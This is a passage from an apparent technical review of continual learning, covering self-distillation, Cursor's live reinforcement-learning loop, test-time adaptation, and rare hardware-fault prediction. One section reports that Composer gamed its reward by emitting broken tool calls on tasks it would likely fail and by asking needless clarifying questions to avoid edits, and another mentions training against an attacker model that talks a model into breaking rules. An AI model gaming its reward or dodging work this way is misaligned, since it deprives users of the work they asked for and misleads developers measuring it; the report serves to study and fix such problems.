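The model was also taught about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training data ended. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after supervised training. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. A model with the right article in its context scored 91% and 100% on the two types of question, so changing the weights gave no advantage in accuracy here.

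Self-distillation also worked better than supervised training when the examples contained only final answers. Supervised training on short medical answers cut the accuracy of a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the responses' original length.

Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computing as supervised training and takes about four times as long. How well it works also depends on model size. On the chemistry task, it did worse than supervised training when the model had 3 billion weights, but scored four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion.

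Under the mode-seeking explanation, KL(student, teacher) should work best, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that the opposite direction did. A student trained on its own answers still did better than one trained on answers written by the same teacher. The source of the text may therefore matter more than the direction of the divergence.

### When self-distillation breaks down

Several versions of self-distillation appeared at about the same time, and *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes them by what the teacher receives. One version gives it the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and another, called SDPO, gives it feedback such as an error message.

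Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model with SDPO on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With a fixed teacher, SDPO quickly raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. But after all four tasks, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before any training. In a version whose teacher followed the student more quickly, scores fell to near zero after the third task. The model trained with GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

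GRPO and SDPO both used on-policy data, so on-policy data alone did not prevent forgetting. GRPO gives each answer a single score, whereas SDPO gives a target for every token. If the teacher favors an odd wording, SDPO can therefore train the student toward it many times in one answer. If the teacher is updated to follow the student, it can then adopt the exaggerated wording and reinforce it in the student.

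Keeping the teacher fixed for ten updates at a time reduced this problem. In training on mathematics alone, the average score on five tests was 71.8% with this schedule and 65.3% with a teacher that changed at every update. Wang and colleagues tested a different version of self-distillation from the one that worked well for Shenfeld and colleagues in a series of three tasks, but developers should still test any version over a long series of updates before relying on it.

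### Cursor's live training loop

Most reinforcement learning takes place in simulations. Cursor, which makes the specialised programming model Composer 2, also trains its models on the behaviour of real users. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out, a simulated computer is fairly easy to build, but a simulated programmer is not. Cursor's loop has five steps:

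1. **Collection.** Software on users' computers records how they respond to the current version of the model. One round covers billions of tokens.
2. **Reward.** Cursor converts the responses into scores. Part of the score depends on the edits that the model makes to the user's code.
3. **Update.** A training program uses the scores to adjust all the model's weights.
4. **Tests.** Cursor runs the new version on a set of benchmarks, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses.
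5. **Release.** If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one, and collection starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, because Cursor updates the version that users have just tried. User feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of it, which makes the loop hard to copy for a company with few users.

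Cursor A/B tested the method on an earlier model, Composer 1.5, by giving different versions to different users and comparing the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself, and all three improved. It does not give the starting rates, the margins of error or the number of updates. For example, if the first change is relative and 80% of edits remained before, the new rate would be 81.8%.

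The account also gives no measure of how well the model retained other skills. Cursor tests for losses before release but published no scores. Hundreds of small updates could add up to a loss that no single test would detect, unless Cursor also compares each version with a much older one. Starting again from the original model would limit this risk. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 model as Composer 2, which suggests that it does not carry every live update into each major version.

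### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

In reinforcement learning, a model can get a high score without doing what its developers intended, which is called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of this in live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the chance of success is 30%. A valid attempt then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a discarded example contributes 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

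In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, so Cursor could not penalise them all. But the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking once a request was clear, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

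Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, because real users notice when their work does not get done. Users do notice when a model stops editing code, but this protection is weaker for faults they cannot see. An edit with a subtle security flaw may stay in a project for months and count as a success, so developers need checks that do not depend on users' immediate reactions.

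Cursor now usually learns how a user responded within an hour of suggesting an edit. On longer tasks, where an agent works alone for several hours, feedback will arrive less often, but it will apply to a finished result. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions trained on a single organisation's work, which would provide much less data.

### Learning from a few attempts in real use

GRPO needs several attempts at the same question, but a deployed agent usually gets only one, since it cannot ask a customer to repeat a conversation. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a system built for this situation. The system stores each attempt with its score and trains an adapter while the agent keeps working. It then loads the updated adapter without interrupting the service.

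CLaaS reuses each attempt in several updates to learn more from little data. This conflicts with on-policy training, because a stored attempt comes from an increasingly old version of the model. To compensate, the system adjusts the weight of old attempts and discards them after a set number of updates. With one of the algorithms, results improved as this limit rose to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

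Fallah and colleagues tested the system on Qwen3-8B with 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The model had to follow complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, and the attacker adapted as the defence improved. After each group, they tested the model on all five groups. The table shows success rates in per cent and forgetting in percentage points.

| Method | Groups not yet seen | Forgetting | All groups at the end |
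|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Past cases in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

PPO and REINFORCE++ learn from scores, while SDPO also uses written feedback through self-distillation. The final score of 75.2% comes from scenarios the model had already practised, so the 61.2% on new groups is better evidence that it had learned something general.

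SDPO did well here, although it collapsed in the series of four tasks. All 100 scenarios required the same basic skill, so successive updates were less likely to conflict. The forgetting score covers only earlier scenarios of this kind, and Fallah and colleagues did not report tests of unrelated abilities.

Including past cases in the context did not help, although it did in the comparison by researchers at Apple and UC San Diego. When an attacker changes its approach, a model has less to copy from earlier cases. CLaaS also had an automatic check that scored every conversation, which many real deployments would first have to build.

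## Adapting at prediction time without labels

Many deployed models have no correct answer or score to learn from when an unfamiliar input arrives, but the input still carries some information. If a camera lens slowly gets dirty, every new photograph shows the dirt, even if nobody has labelled the objects in it. Test-time adaptation uses this kind of evidence to adjust a model's weights while the model makes predictions. It responds to a change at once, whereas a drift alarm only alerts the operator, but there are no labels to confirm that the response was right.

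### Training on a task made from the input

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, gave an image classifier a second task: working out which way up a picture is. A program rotates the picture, so it already has the right answer. The method goes as follows:

1. Before release, developers train a network whose early layers feed two branches. One branch names the object, and the other predicts whether the image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
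2. When a new image arrives, the program makes randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies, and the second branch predicts their angles.
3. Ten small updates to the shared layers reduce the error in these predictions.
4. The updated network names the object.
5. The program restores the original weights before the next image. In an online version, it makes one update per image and keeps it.

Learning about rotation helps to name objects only if both tasks need similar changes to the shared weights. Let g₁ be the gradient of the naming loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) and g₂ the gradient of the rotation loss. A small update of size η on the rotation task changes the naming loss by about

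−η × (g₁ · g₂)

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. This is the same overlap that caused forgetting in the two-weight model, but here it can be useful. Sun and colleagues measured it on 75 sets of distorted images and found a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in accuracy.

The made-up task must be neither trivial nor impossible. On a set of video frames, test-time training with a rotation-prediction task raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but accuracy on aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Most of the aeroplane images had black margins that revealed the rotation, and even a person often cannot tell whether a picture of a plane in the sky has been rotated. For a model that predicts disk failure, the task could be to predict a drive's temperature from its other readings. This would help only if the patterns that predict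 temperature also predict failure.

### Making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, needed no second task. They adjusted a model to make its predictions more confident, because confident predictions are more often right and distorted images tend to produce less confident ones. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. With two classes and natural logarithms, the values are:

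| Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 |

Tent works on a network's normalisation layers, which put internal signals on a common scale. Each layer turns a signal x into

γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the signal's average and standard deviation, and γ and β are weights. For each batch of inputs, Tent takes these steps:

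1. It replaces μ and σ with the values for the current batch.
2. It makes its predictions and calculates their average entropy.
3. It adjusts γ and β slightly to reduce that entropy. They make up less than 1% of the model's weights, and the rest stay fixed.
4. It uses the new γ and β on the next batch.

Much of the benefit comes from using new averages. Suppose a model learned from drives that average 30°C with a standard deviation of 3, and a new make averages 40°C with the same spread. A 43°C drive of the new make is 4.3 standard deviations above the old average but only 1 above the average for its make. In a test on heavily distorted photographs in ten categories, using new averages alone cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the full method cut it to 14.3%.

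Tent can also make a model worse. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested 75 combinations of distortion and severity. Tent raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest severity and from 86.9% to 90.9% at the lowest. But each of the three methods they tried made the model worse in six or seven combinations, mainly mild changes such as light fog, where the original model was already right at least 90% of the time. Without labels, an operator would have trouble telling these cases from the ones where adaptation helps.

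### How errors reinforce themselves

Entropy measures a model's confidence, regardless of whether its answer is right. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6, an update that lowers the entropy of that prediction makes the wrong answer more likely. The model then becomes more likely to make the same mistake on similar inputs, and the next update reinforces it. A model can reach zero entropy by giving the same answer to every input with complete certainty. Researchers call this collapse, although some use the word for any adapted model that becomes less accurate than the original.

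Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, showed the problem with photographs in 100 categories and 15 kinds of distortion, one after another. Tent's error was 37.2% on the first kind and 90.4% on the last, where the original model's error was only 41.2%. Their own method, CoTTA, adds three protections:

- As in self-distillation, a teacher copy of the model supplies the answers for training. Its weights are a running average of the adapting model's weights, so a single bad update has little effect on it.
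- If the original model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its answers over many altered copies, 32 in the smaller image tests.
- After each update, about 1% of the weights, chosen at random, return to their original values.

Over the whole stream, CoTTA's average error was 32.5%, compared with 60.9% for Tent and 46.4% for the original model.

They also tested models that label every part of a street scene, on a stream of images that cycled through fog, night, rain and snow ten times. The score measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. Tent's night score fell from 40.2% in the first round to 29.8% in the last, while CoTTA's stayed at about 41%.

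### Long streams and periodic resets

These streams were too short to show whether CoTTA would keep working on longer ones. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual benchmark, in which one distortion faded as another grew stronger. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the usual benchmark and on long streams at three levels of difficulty.

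| Method | Usual benchmark | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New averages only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA beat the original model on the usual benchmark but fell below it on all three long streams. Of the earlier methods that trained the weights, only EATA beat the original model throughout this table. EATA skips uncertain or repetitive inputs and penalises changes to the weights. With a different type of network, however, it scored 38.5% on the medium stream, below the original model's 42.0%.

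RDumb uses EATA's rules for choosing inputs but replaces the penalty with a reset to the original weights after every 1,000 updates. It matched or beat every more elaborate method in the table.

Resets lose little accuracy because the model adapts quickly. In a separate test, its accuracy on each distortion peaked after about 200 updates, then fell more slowly than it had risen. The exact interval between resets also mattered little once it was long enough. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

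Newer work has improved on fixed resets in some conditions. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) explains why an averaged teacher only delays collapse. If the teacher keeps a share β of its weights at each update, the original model's share after n updates is βⁿ. At the common setting of β = 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 updates and about 0.005% after 10,000. By then, the teacher consists almost entirely of weights shaped by the model's own guesses.

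Sójka and colleagues therefore froze the teacher at its original weights. On long streams with batches of ten images, this raised CoTTA's average accuracy from 16.9% to 42.1%, compared with 36.4% for the original model. But a frozen teacher limits how far the model can adapt. On one stream with batches of 64, freezing it reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. With batches of 64, RDumb still had the best average of all the methods, at 53.3%. With batches of ten, it scored 46.2%, while the best method with a frozen teacher scored 48.8%.

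A system can also reset when it shows signs of collapse. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) measures how heavily a batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its running average, the system resets the layers nearest the output, and more layers if the rise is large. Adding this to ROID, an existing method, raised accuracy on the hard long streams from 12.5% to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for fixed resets. On the easy streams, the gain was less than two points. When the distortions on a hard stream lasted for unpredictable periods, fixed resets slightly reduced accuracy, while the new method still raised it.

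### Temporary and lasting updates in language models

Language models can train at test time on any text they read by learning to predict each next word. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), a model trains on a long text as it reads, which compresses the text into its weights. Its initial training prepares it to learn well in this way. With 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, the model ran 2.7 times as fast as one that compares each token with all earlier ones. The two models' prediction loss improved in the same way with longer contexts.

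*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) uses small updates to help a model find relevant passages in a long text. A standard model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens, so a relevant token's share can shrink as the text gets longer. If its attention score is 5 points above that of every other token, it receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + n) of the attention, where n is the number of other tokens. That is 13% among 1,000 others but 0.15% among 100,000. In the paper's experiments, spending computing power on a little training on the text worked better than spending it on having the model write out more reasoning.

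Mirtaheri and colleagues note that most test-time training methods for language models adapt the model to one input, one task or a fixed set of questions and then reset it. The reset prevents errors in an update from affecting later users, but it also discards anything that could help with the next task. Hou and colleagues count adaptation during use as continual learning only if it persists and influences later behaviour. Lasting updates can build on one another, but their errors can also accumulate.

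Test-time reinforcement learning (Zuo et al., 2025) trains a model on unlabelled questions. The model answers each question many times, and the training program rewards answers that match the most common one. If the right answer appears 40% of the time and each wrong answer at most 10%, the most common answer is almost certain to be right, so the model can learn to give it reliably.

If one wrong answer appears 40% of the time and the right one 30%, the same procedure reinforces the wrong answer. The average score is 0.4, so the wrong answer has an advantage of 0.6 and the right one −0.4. Each update makes the wrong answer more common and widens its lead. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common on harder questions, and gives more weight to answers that pass an outside tool's check. In the worst case, according to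 *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training can eliminate correct answers altogether.

Majority votes can still be useful when many of them are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains that each update combines many questions, so unrelated errors pull the weights in different directions and largely cancel out. Errors from a shared misconception all pull the same way, so a larger batch does not remove them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model's bias towards a wrong majority generally cannot be identified without outside information. Its method makes smaller updates when the vote is unreliable, which reduces only the harm from taking too few votes. The method matched or beat the strongest alternative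 in 24 of 30 settings.

### Gradual changes and rare faults

Test-time adaptation works best when inputs change often and gradually but the right answers stay the same, as with weather or an ageing camera. When Wang, Fink and colleagues increased and decreased the distortions gradually, CoTTA's error was 10.4%, compared with 24.8% for the original model. Tent's was 30.7%, so even gradual change requires protection against accumulated errors. Resets provide protection and take little compute, and an operator can also keep the original model running for comparison.

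None of these methods can detect that the right answer has changed. After the change in drive software, the disk model would only become more confident in its outdated rule about error counts.

Reducing entropy is particularly unsuited to predicting rare faults, although the long-stream tests used images rather than fault records. Suppose one drive in 1,000 is about to fail and the model gives that drive a 30% chance of failure. This is a strong warning, but reducing entropy pushes any probability below 50% towards zero. It also pushes the log-odds down about four times as strongly at 30% as at 1%, so the failing drive becomes harder to tell from healthy ones. About 94% of batches of 64 drives would contain no failing drive, so most updates would come from healthy drives alone.

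Collapse would also be hard to notice, because faults are so rare that a model calling every drive healthy makes almost the same predictions as a perfect one. As Lim and colleagues acknowledge, without labels nobody can tell whether one-sided predictions come from collapse or from one-sided data. Some methods prevent collapse by pushing a model towards predicting all classes equally often, but the disk model would then move towards flagging half the drives as faulty.

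Even replacing the averages can hide a fault. If the cooling fails in one rack and every drive in the batch runs 10°C hotter, subtracting the batch's average removes the warning sign. An operator could avoid this by calculating each make's normal temperature from months of records across many racks.

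## Learning to predict rare hardware faults from few examples

Suppose the disk operator runs 100,000 disks and 1% of them fail in a year, or about 83 a month. A model that never gives a warning would be correct for about 99.9% of disks each month, but useless. This problem is called class imbalance. Healthy disks outnumber failing ones so heavily that accuracy mostly measures how well a model recognises healthy disks.

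A better model has a recall of 80% and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy disks. Each month it flags about 67 failing disks and 100 healthy ones, so its precision is 67 / 167, or 40%. In general,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where r is the recall, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of disks that fail in the month. When p is tiny, a small change in it has a large effect on precision.

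Backblaze's recent data show an annual failure rate somewhat above 1%. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 drives between April and June 2026, an annualized rate of 1.73%. The rate was 1.24% in the previous quarter (Backblaze, 2026) and 1.36% over 2025. At 1.73%, the invented fleet would lose 144 disks a month, and the same model's precision would be 54%.

Failure rates vary much more between drive models. In that quarter, Backblaze's largest group, 45,665 drives from Western Digital, failed at 0.55% a year, while 965 old Seagate drives failed at 9.33%. With the same recall and false alarm rate, precision would be 27% on the first group and 86% on the second. If a model's precision falls after an update, the operator should therefore check whether the mix of disks has changed before blaming the update.

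### Few failures and late labels

A new disk type with 2,000 units and a 1% annual failure rate produces about 20 failures a year, or one every 18 days. Backblaze's first 26-terabyte drives show how slowly examples of failure accumulate. The company had 1,201 of these drives at the end of 2025 and recorded one failure that quarter. It recorded four more in the next quarter and 12 in the one after, by which time it had 7,212 of the drives.

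Twenty failures are also too few for a precise test. If a model flags 16 of them, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The separate fault monitor described earlier needed about 22 faults to detect that recall had dropped from 80% to 30%. The new disk type would take 13 months to produce that many.

Daily readings from one disk add less information than their number suggests, because records from successive days are nearly identical. If a model predicts failure within thirty days, each failing disk supplies up to 30 positive records, so 20 failures give up to 600. *FreqCondNorm* cites a study by Wheat and colleagues of a similar problem in machine diagnosis, where many widely cited results were inflated because readings from the same run of a machine appeared in both the training and test data. All the records from one disk should therefore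 go into either the training data or the test data.

A shorter prediction period makes the imbalance worse. The disk model in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) uses a label for whether a drive failed the following day. With that label, fewer than three of the invented fleet's 100,000 daily records would be positive.

The first failures of a new drive type are also unrepresentative, because they come from young drives. The 26-terabyte drives were 3.4 months old on average in mid-2026, so their records contain nothing about wear after five years. Failures from wear can rise quickly once they begin. One of Backblaze's 12-terabyte models, averaging about seven years old, had 95 failures in the first quarter of 2026 and 180 in the second.

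Some working drives are labeled as failed at first. Every day, a Backblaze program compares the drives reporting readings with those that reported the day before, and it logs a missing drive as a failure. If the drive reappears before the end of the quarter, the program withdraws the label. In 2025, one Toshiba model reached an apparent annual failure rate of 16.95%, which Backblaze linked to routine software work with the manufacturer. A fault predictor trained on those labels could have learned to predict maintenance instead of failures. The program also misses drives that fail on their first day, because they never enter the records, and Backblaze says it has probably undercounted such failures.

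Even failures with correct labels may have different causes. In early 2026, Backblaze found two mechanical problems in one drive model. One affected writing, and the other appeared when drives lost power and restarted. Depending on its age, a drive could have had either problem, both or neither. If the 20 failures of a new type divide evenly between two such faults, the prediction model has only 10 examples of each.

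### How old faults disappear from the training data

*Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) studied disk models that retrain regularly on a window of recent data covering half of the total period. Retraining on recent data keeps a model current, but the new training data has no examples of a fault that last occurred before the window began.

Replaying a random sample does not solve this, because the sample contains very few faults. In this fleet, a store of 10,000 daily records would hold about eight from disks within thirty days of failure. If an older fault causes 5% of failures, the store has about a two-thirds chance of containing no record of it.

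A protected store avoids this by reserving space for examples of faults. The operator keeps every confirmed failure and gives each known type of fault a minimum share of every training round. These records rarely take up much space. Backblaze's lifetime table listed 20,212 drive failures by March 2026. Thirty daily records for each failure, with 30 readings per record, would fit in about 73 megabytes.

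The store should also record each drive's model, age and software version, so that the operator can remove cases that no longer apply.

Another danger is repeating the same few fault records too often. If faults make up 10% of a million training records and the store has only 600 fault records from 20 disks, training uses each one about 167 times. The model may then memorise those disks instead of learning what they have in common. The evidence for replay comes mostly from images and text, so it is still uncertain whether a protected store helps with rare hardware faults.

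### Balancing the classes and weighting the costs

Developers can also change how much each class counts in training by discarding healthy cases, repeating faulty ones or multiplying the loss on each fault by a fixed number. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) describes a study that gave failures 100 times the weight of other cases. Its model detected every failure and classified the healthy cases almost perfectly.

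These methods prevent a model from ignoring faults, but they add no new information. If 20 failures each get a weight of 100, the model still has only 20 examples to learn from, and any mislabeled example also counts 100 times.

They also distort the model's probabilities. If faults make up a share q of the training data but a share p of real cases, the correction is

true odds = model's odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

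Suppose the operator trains a model on equal numbers of failing and healthy disks, and the model gives a disk a 90% chance of failing within a month. The model's odds are 9 to 1, but only one disk in 1,200 fails each month, so the corrected probability is about 0.75%.

Test data should keep the real proportions of healthy and faulty cases. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* kept them, removing some healthy cases only from the training data. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, the model with 40% precision in the fleet would appear to have 99.9% precision.

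Costs determine when a warning is worthwhile. Dhande, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance*, assume that a missed fault in a factory machine costs $25,000, a correct warning $5,000 and a false alarm $500. If p is the probability of a fault, a warning is cheaper when

5,000p + 500(1 − p) < 25,000p

which is true whenever p is above about 2.4%. A model that waits until a fault is more likely than not would miss many faults worth acting on.

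The test data contained 2,000 simulated machines, of which 66 had faults. A policy of never warning was 96.7% accurate but cost $1.65 million, while warning about every machine would have cost about $1.30 million. A random forest with a threshold chosen to minimise cost saved 70.8% compared with never warning, close to the 80% that perfect predictions would have saved.

These results depend on how common faults are. Warning about every machine would cost about 24 times as much as never warning if faults occurred at the disk fleet's rate of one in 1,200 and the costs stayed the same. The simulated data also left out purely random faults, which no model could have predicted.

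### Separate or shared models for GPU faults

In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested fault prediction on graphics processors (GPUs) at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They trained a separate model for each of four faults because the warning signs differed. For example, overheating followed sustained rises in temperature, while memory faults followed scattered error codes.

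The system, Falcon, scores the chance of a fault within six hours. It warns only if enough of the latest scores are above a threshold, then suppresses repeated warnings for a set period. A warning counted as correct if the fault occurred within 48 hours.

It also compares each GPU with others on the same machine doing the same job. If all eight run hot, the workload is probably the cause, but if only one does, that GPU may be failing.

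The table compares the separate models with one shared model on a test set of later data. The counts are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

| Fault | Faults in test | Separate: found | Separate: false alarms | Shared: found | Shared: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed memory repair | 26 | 11 | 7 | 21 | 77 |
| Unknown power error | 10 | 7 | 25 | 7 | 25 |
| High temperature | 15 | 12 | 7 | 13 | 24 |
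| Uncorrected memory errors | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that one model does not suit every fault. The separate models had better precision, but the shared model found 12 more of the 57 faults and raised 99 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra fault. The shared model is the better choice if missing a fault is worse than raising about eight false alarms. A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds until both approaches gave the same number of false alarms.

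At ByteDance, a false alarm can mean moving work to other machines, running stress tests and inspecting the GPU by hand. The company therefore set the released system, which predicts failed memory repairs, to favour precision, and 80% of its warnings were correct. For the faults the test models caught, the median warning time was between 17 and 36 hours, long enough to move a job or schedule a repair.

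The counts are small, especially for uncorrected memory errors, where one more detected fault would raise recall from 33% to 50%. Milder errors may be another source of examples. *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Mitigation of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field* (2024) cites several studies in which server memory was more likely to have an uncorrected error if it had already had errors that the hardware could correct. The paper also argues that standard scores are not enough to judge a predictor, and that operators should compare the computing time it saves with the time spent on training, prediction and prevention.

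The Bosch results suggest that a shared model can also help when a fault is common in one type of hardware and rare in another. For a new disk type, a practical compromise is to start with a model trained on all disk types and add a specialised model only after enough failures have occurred to test it.

### Synthetic faults

Developers can try to make up for a shortage of failure examples by generating more. A simple method is to average the readings from two real failures, but if the failures had different causes, the result may not resemble any real failure. For example, averaging the readings from a hot disk with no read errors and a cool disk with 1,000 gives a warm disk with 500.

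Generative networks can learn more complicated patterns, but they still need examples. Twenty failures are too few to show the range of ways a disk can fail, so a generator trained on them will mostly produce variations on those 20. Hurtado and colleagues note that synthetic data do not always transfer to real machines, and that models trained on simulated data tend to do poorly under other conditions.

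A simulation can add something new if it correctly represents how the system works. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would turn it towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The real Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm was stronger than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other purposes.

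Disk operators seldom have a comparable simulation. They could simulate a known process, such as overheating after a fan stops, but not a fault that nobody has thought of.

### Anomaly detection and human inspection

Anomaly detection needs no examples of faults. The model learns what normal readings look like and flags the readings that differ most from them. Because unusual readings are often harmless, operators usually limit the number of alerts. If the disk operator investigated the most unusual 1% of disks each month, it would get 1,000 alerts. Even if all 83 failing disks were among them, precision would be only 8.3%. At ten minutes per alert, the inspections would take about 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job.

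Some faults give little or no sign before they happen. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines GPUs that suddenly lost contact with their host machines at a German computing centre. Temperature, power use and other readings often stayed normal until the failure, then disappeared. In such cases, missing data are the main evidence of the fault, so a program that fills gaps with estimated values can hide the fault.

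In the study, monitoring the flow of data as well as the readings gave earlier warnings than monitoring the GPUs alone. But the study covered only seven of these incidents, five of them with complete records, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

People can use evidence that is missing from a model's inputs. When an old group of drives at Backblaze reached an annual failure rate of 10.29% in late 2025, staff ruled out temperature and suspected vibration. For the two mechanical problems, they noticed that some failures followed restarts, so they restarted the affected systems less often and kept them in reserve. Either response would be hard to learn from a few rows of disk readings.

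With only 83 failures a month, an operator can have someone investigate each one and record its cause. These records can also improve the protected store. However, a person can inspect an unfamiliar disk before it fails only if something flags it, and a model that confidently classifies every unfamiliar disk as healthy won't flag the ones that most need inspection.

### The optical network experiment

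In *Experimental Demonstration of Online Learning-Based Concept Drift Adaptation for Failure Detection*, Moiz Ali, Prilepsky and colleagues (2026) studied models that were trained on gradual faults and then given sudden ones. The data came from a laboratory optical network, which sends signals as light through glass fibres. A device weakened the light to imitate faults. The models had to detect faults from the signal's error rate and its strength relative to background noise.

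The researchers trained three kinds of model on the gradual faults: logistic regression (a simple linear model), naive Bayes (which treats each reading as separate evidence) and an adaptive random forest. They then presented the sudden faults, one reading at a time, to two copies of each model. The fixed copy only made predictions, while the online copy also received the correct answer after each prediction and updated itself.

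The online copies adapted much better. Their accuracy, measured over windows of 500 readings, improved by up to 70% for logistic regression and up to 55% for the random forest. The fixed models had an AUC of about 0.5, which means they were no better than guessing at ranking faulty readings above normal ones. The online models' AUC dipped when conditions changed, then rose to about 0.75. Updating added 0.006 to 0.26 milliseconds per reading.

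The added delay is negligible for most purposes, but an AUC of 0.75 is far too low for predicting a fault as rare as a disk failure. If the scores of healthy and failing disks follow bell curves of equal width, a model with that AUC catches only 1.6% of failing disks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. To catch 80% at the same false alarm rate, as in the invented fleet, the model would need an AUC of about 0.997.

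The experiment also made adaptation easier than it would be in practice. The online models received each correct answer immediately, whereas a real operator may need hours or weeks to confirm a fault. The researchers created the change by joining two datasets, so gradual faults stopped and sudden ones began at a single point, but in a real network both would occur together.

They also increased the number of sudden faults by random oversampling, which repeats existing examples. The online random forest then returned to 100% accuracy. Some of that recovery may come from recognizing repeated examples, and a real network would not produce so many faults in quick succession.

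The published results cover only sudden faults. The online models may have become worse at detecting gradual ones, because nothing in the method protected that ability. Retesting both copies on gradual faults left out of training would have measured any loss.

### Predicting a fault with no examples

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from a model's training data to test whether it could predict them after learning only from weaker ones. Weather researchers use "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but has never appeared in the records.

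They trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had no examples in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5. A third had the same number of examples removed at random, to test whether having less data was enough to cause errors. All three then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

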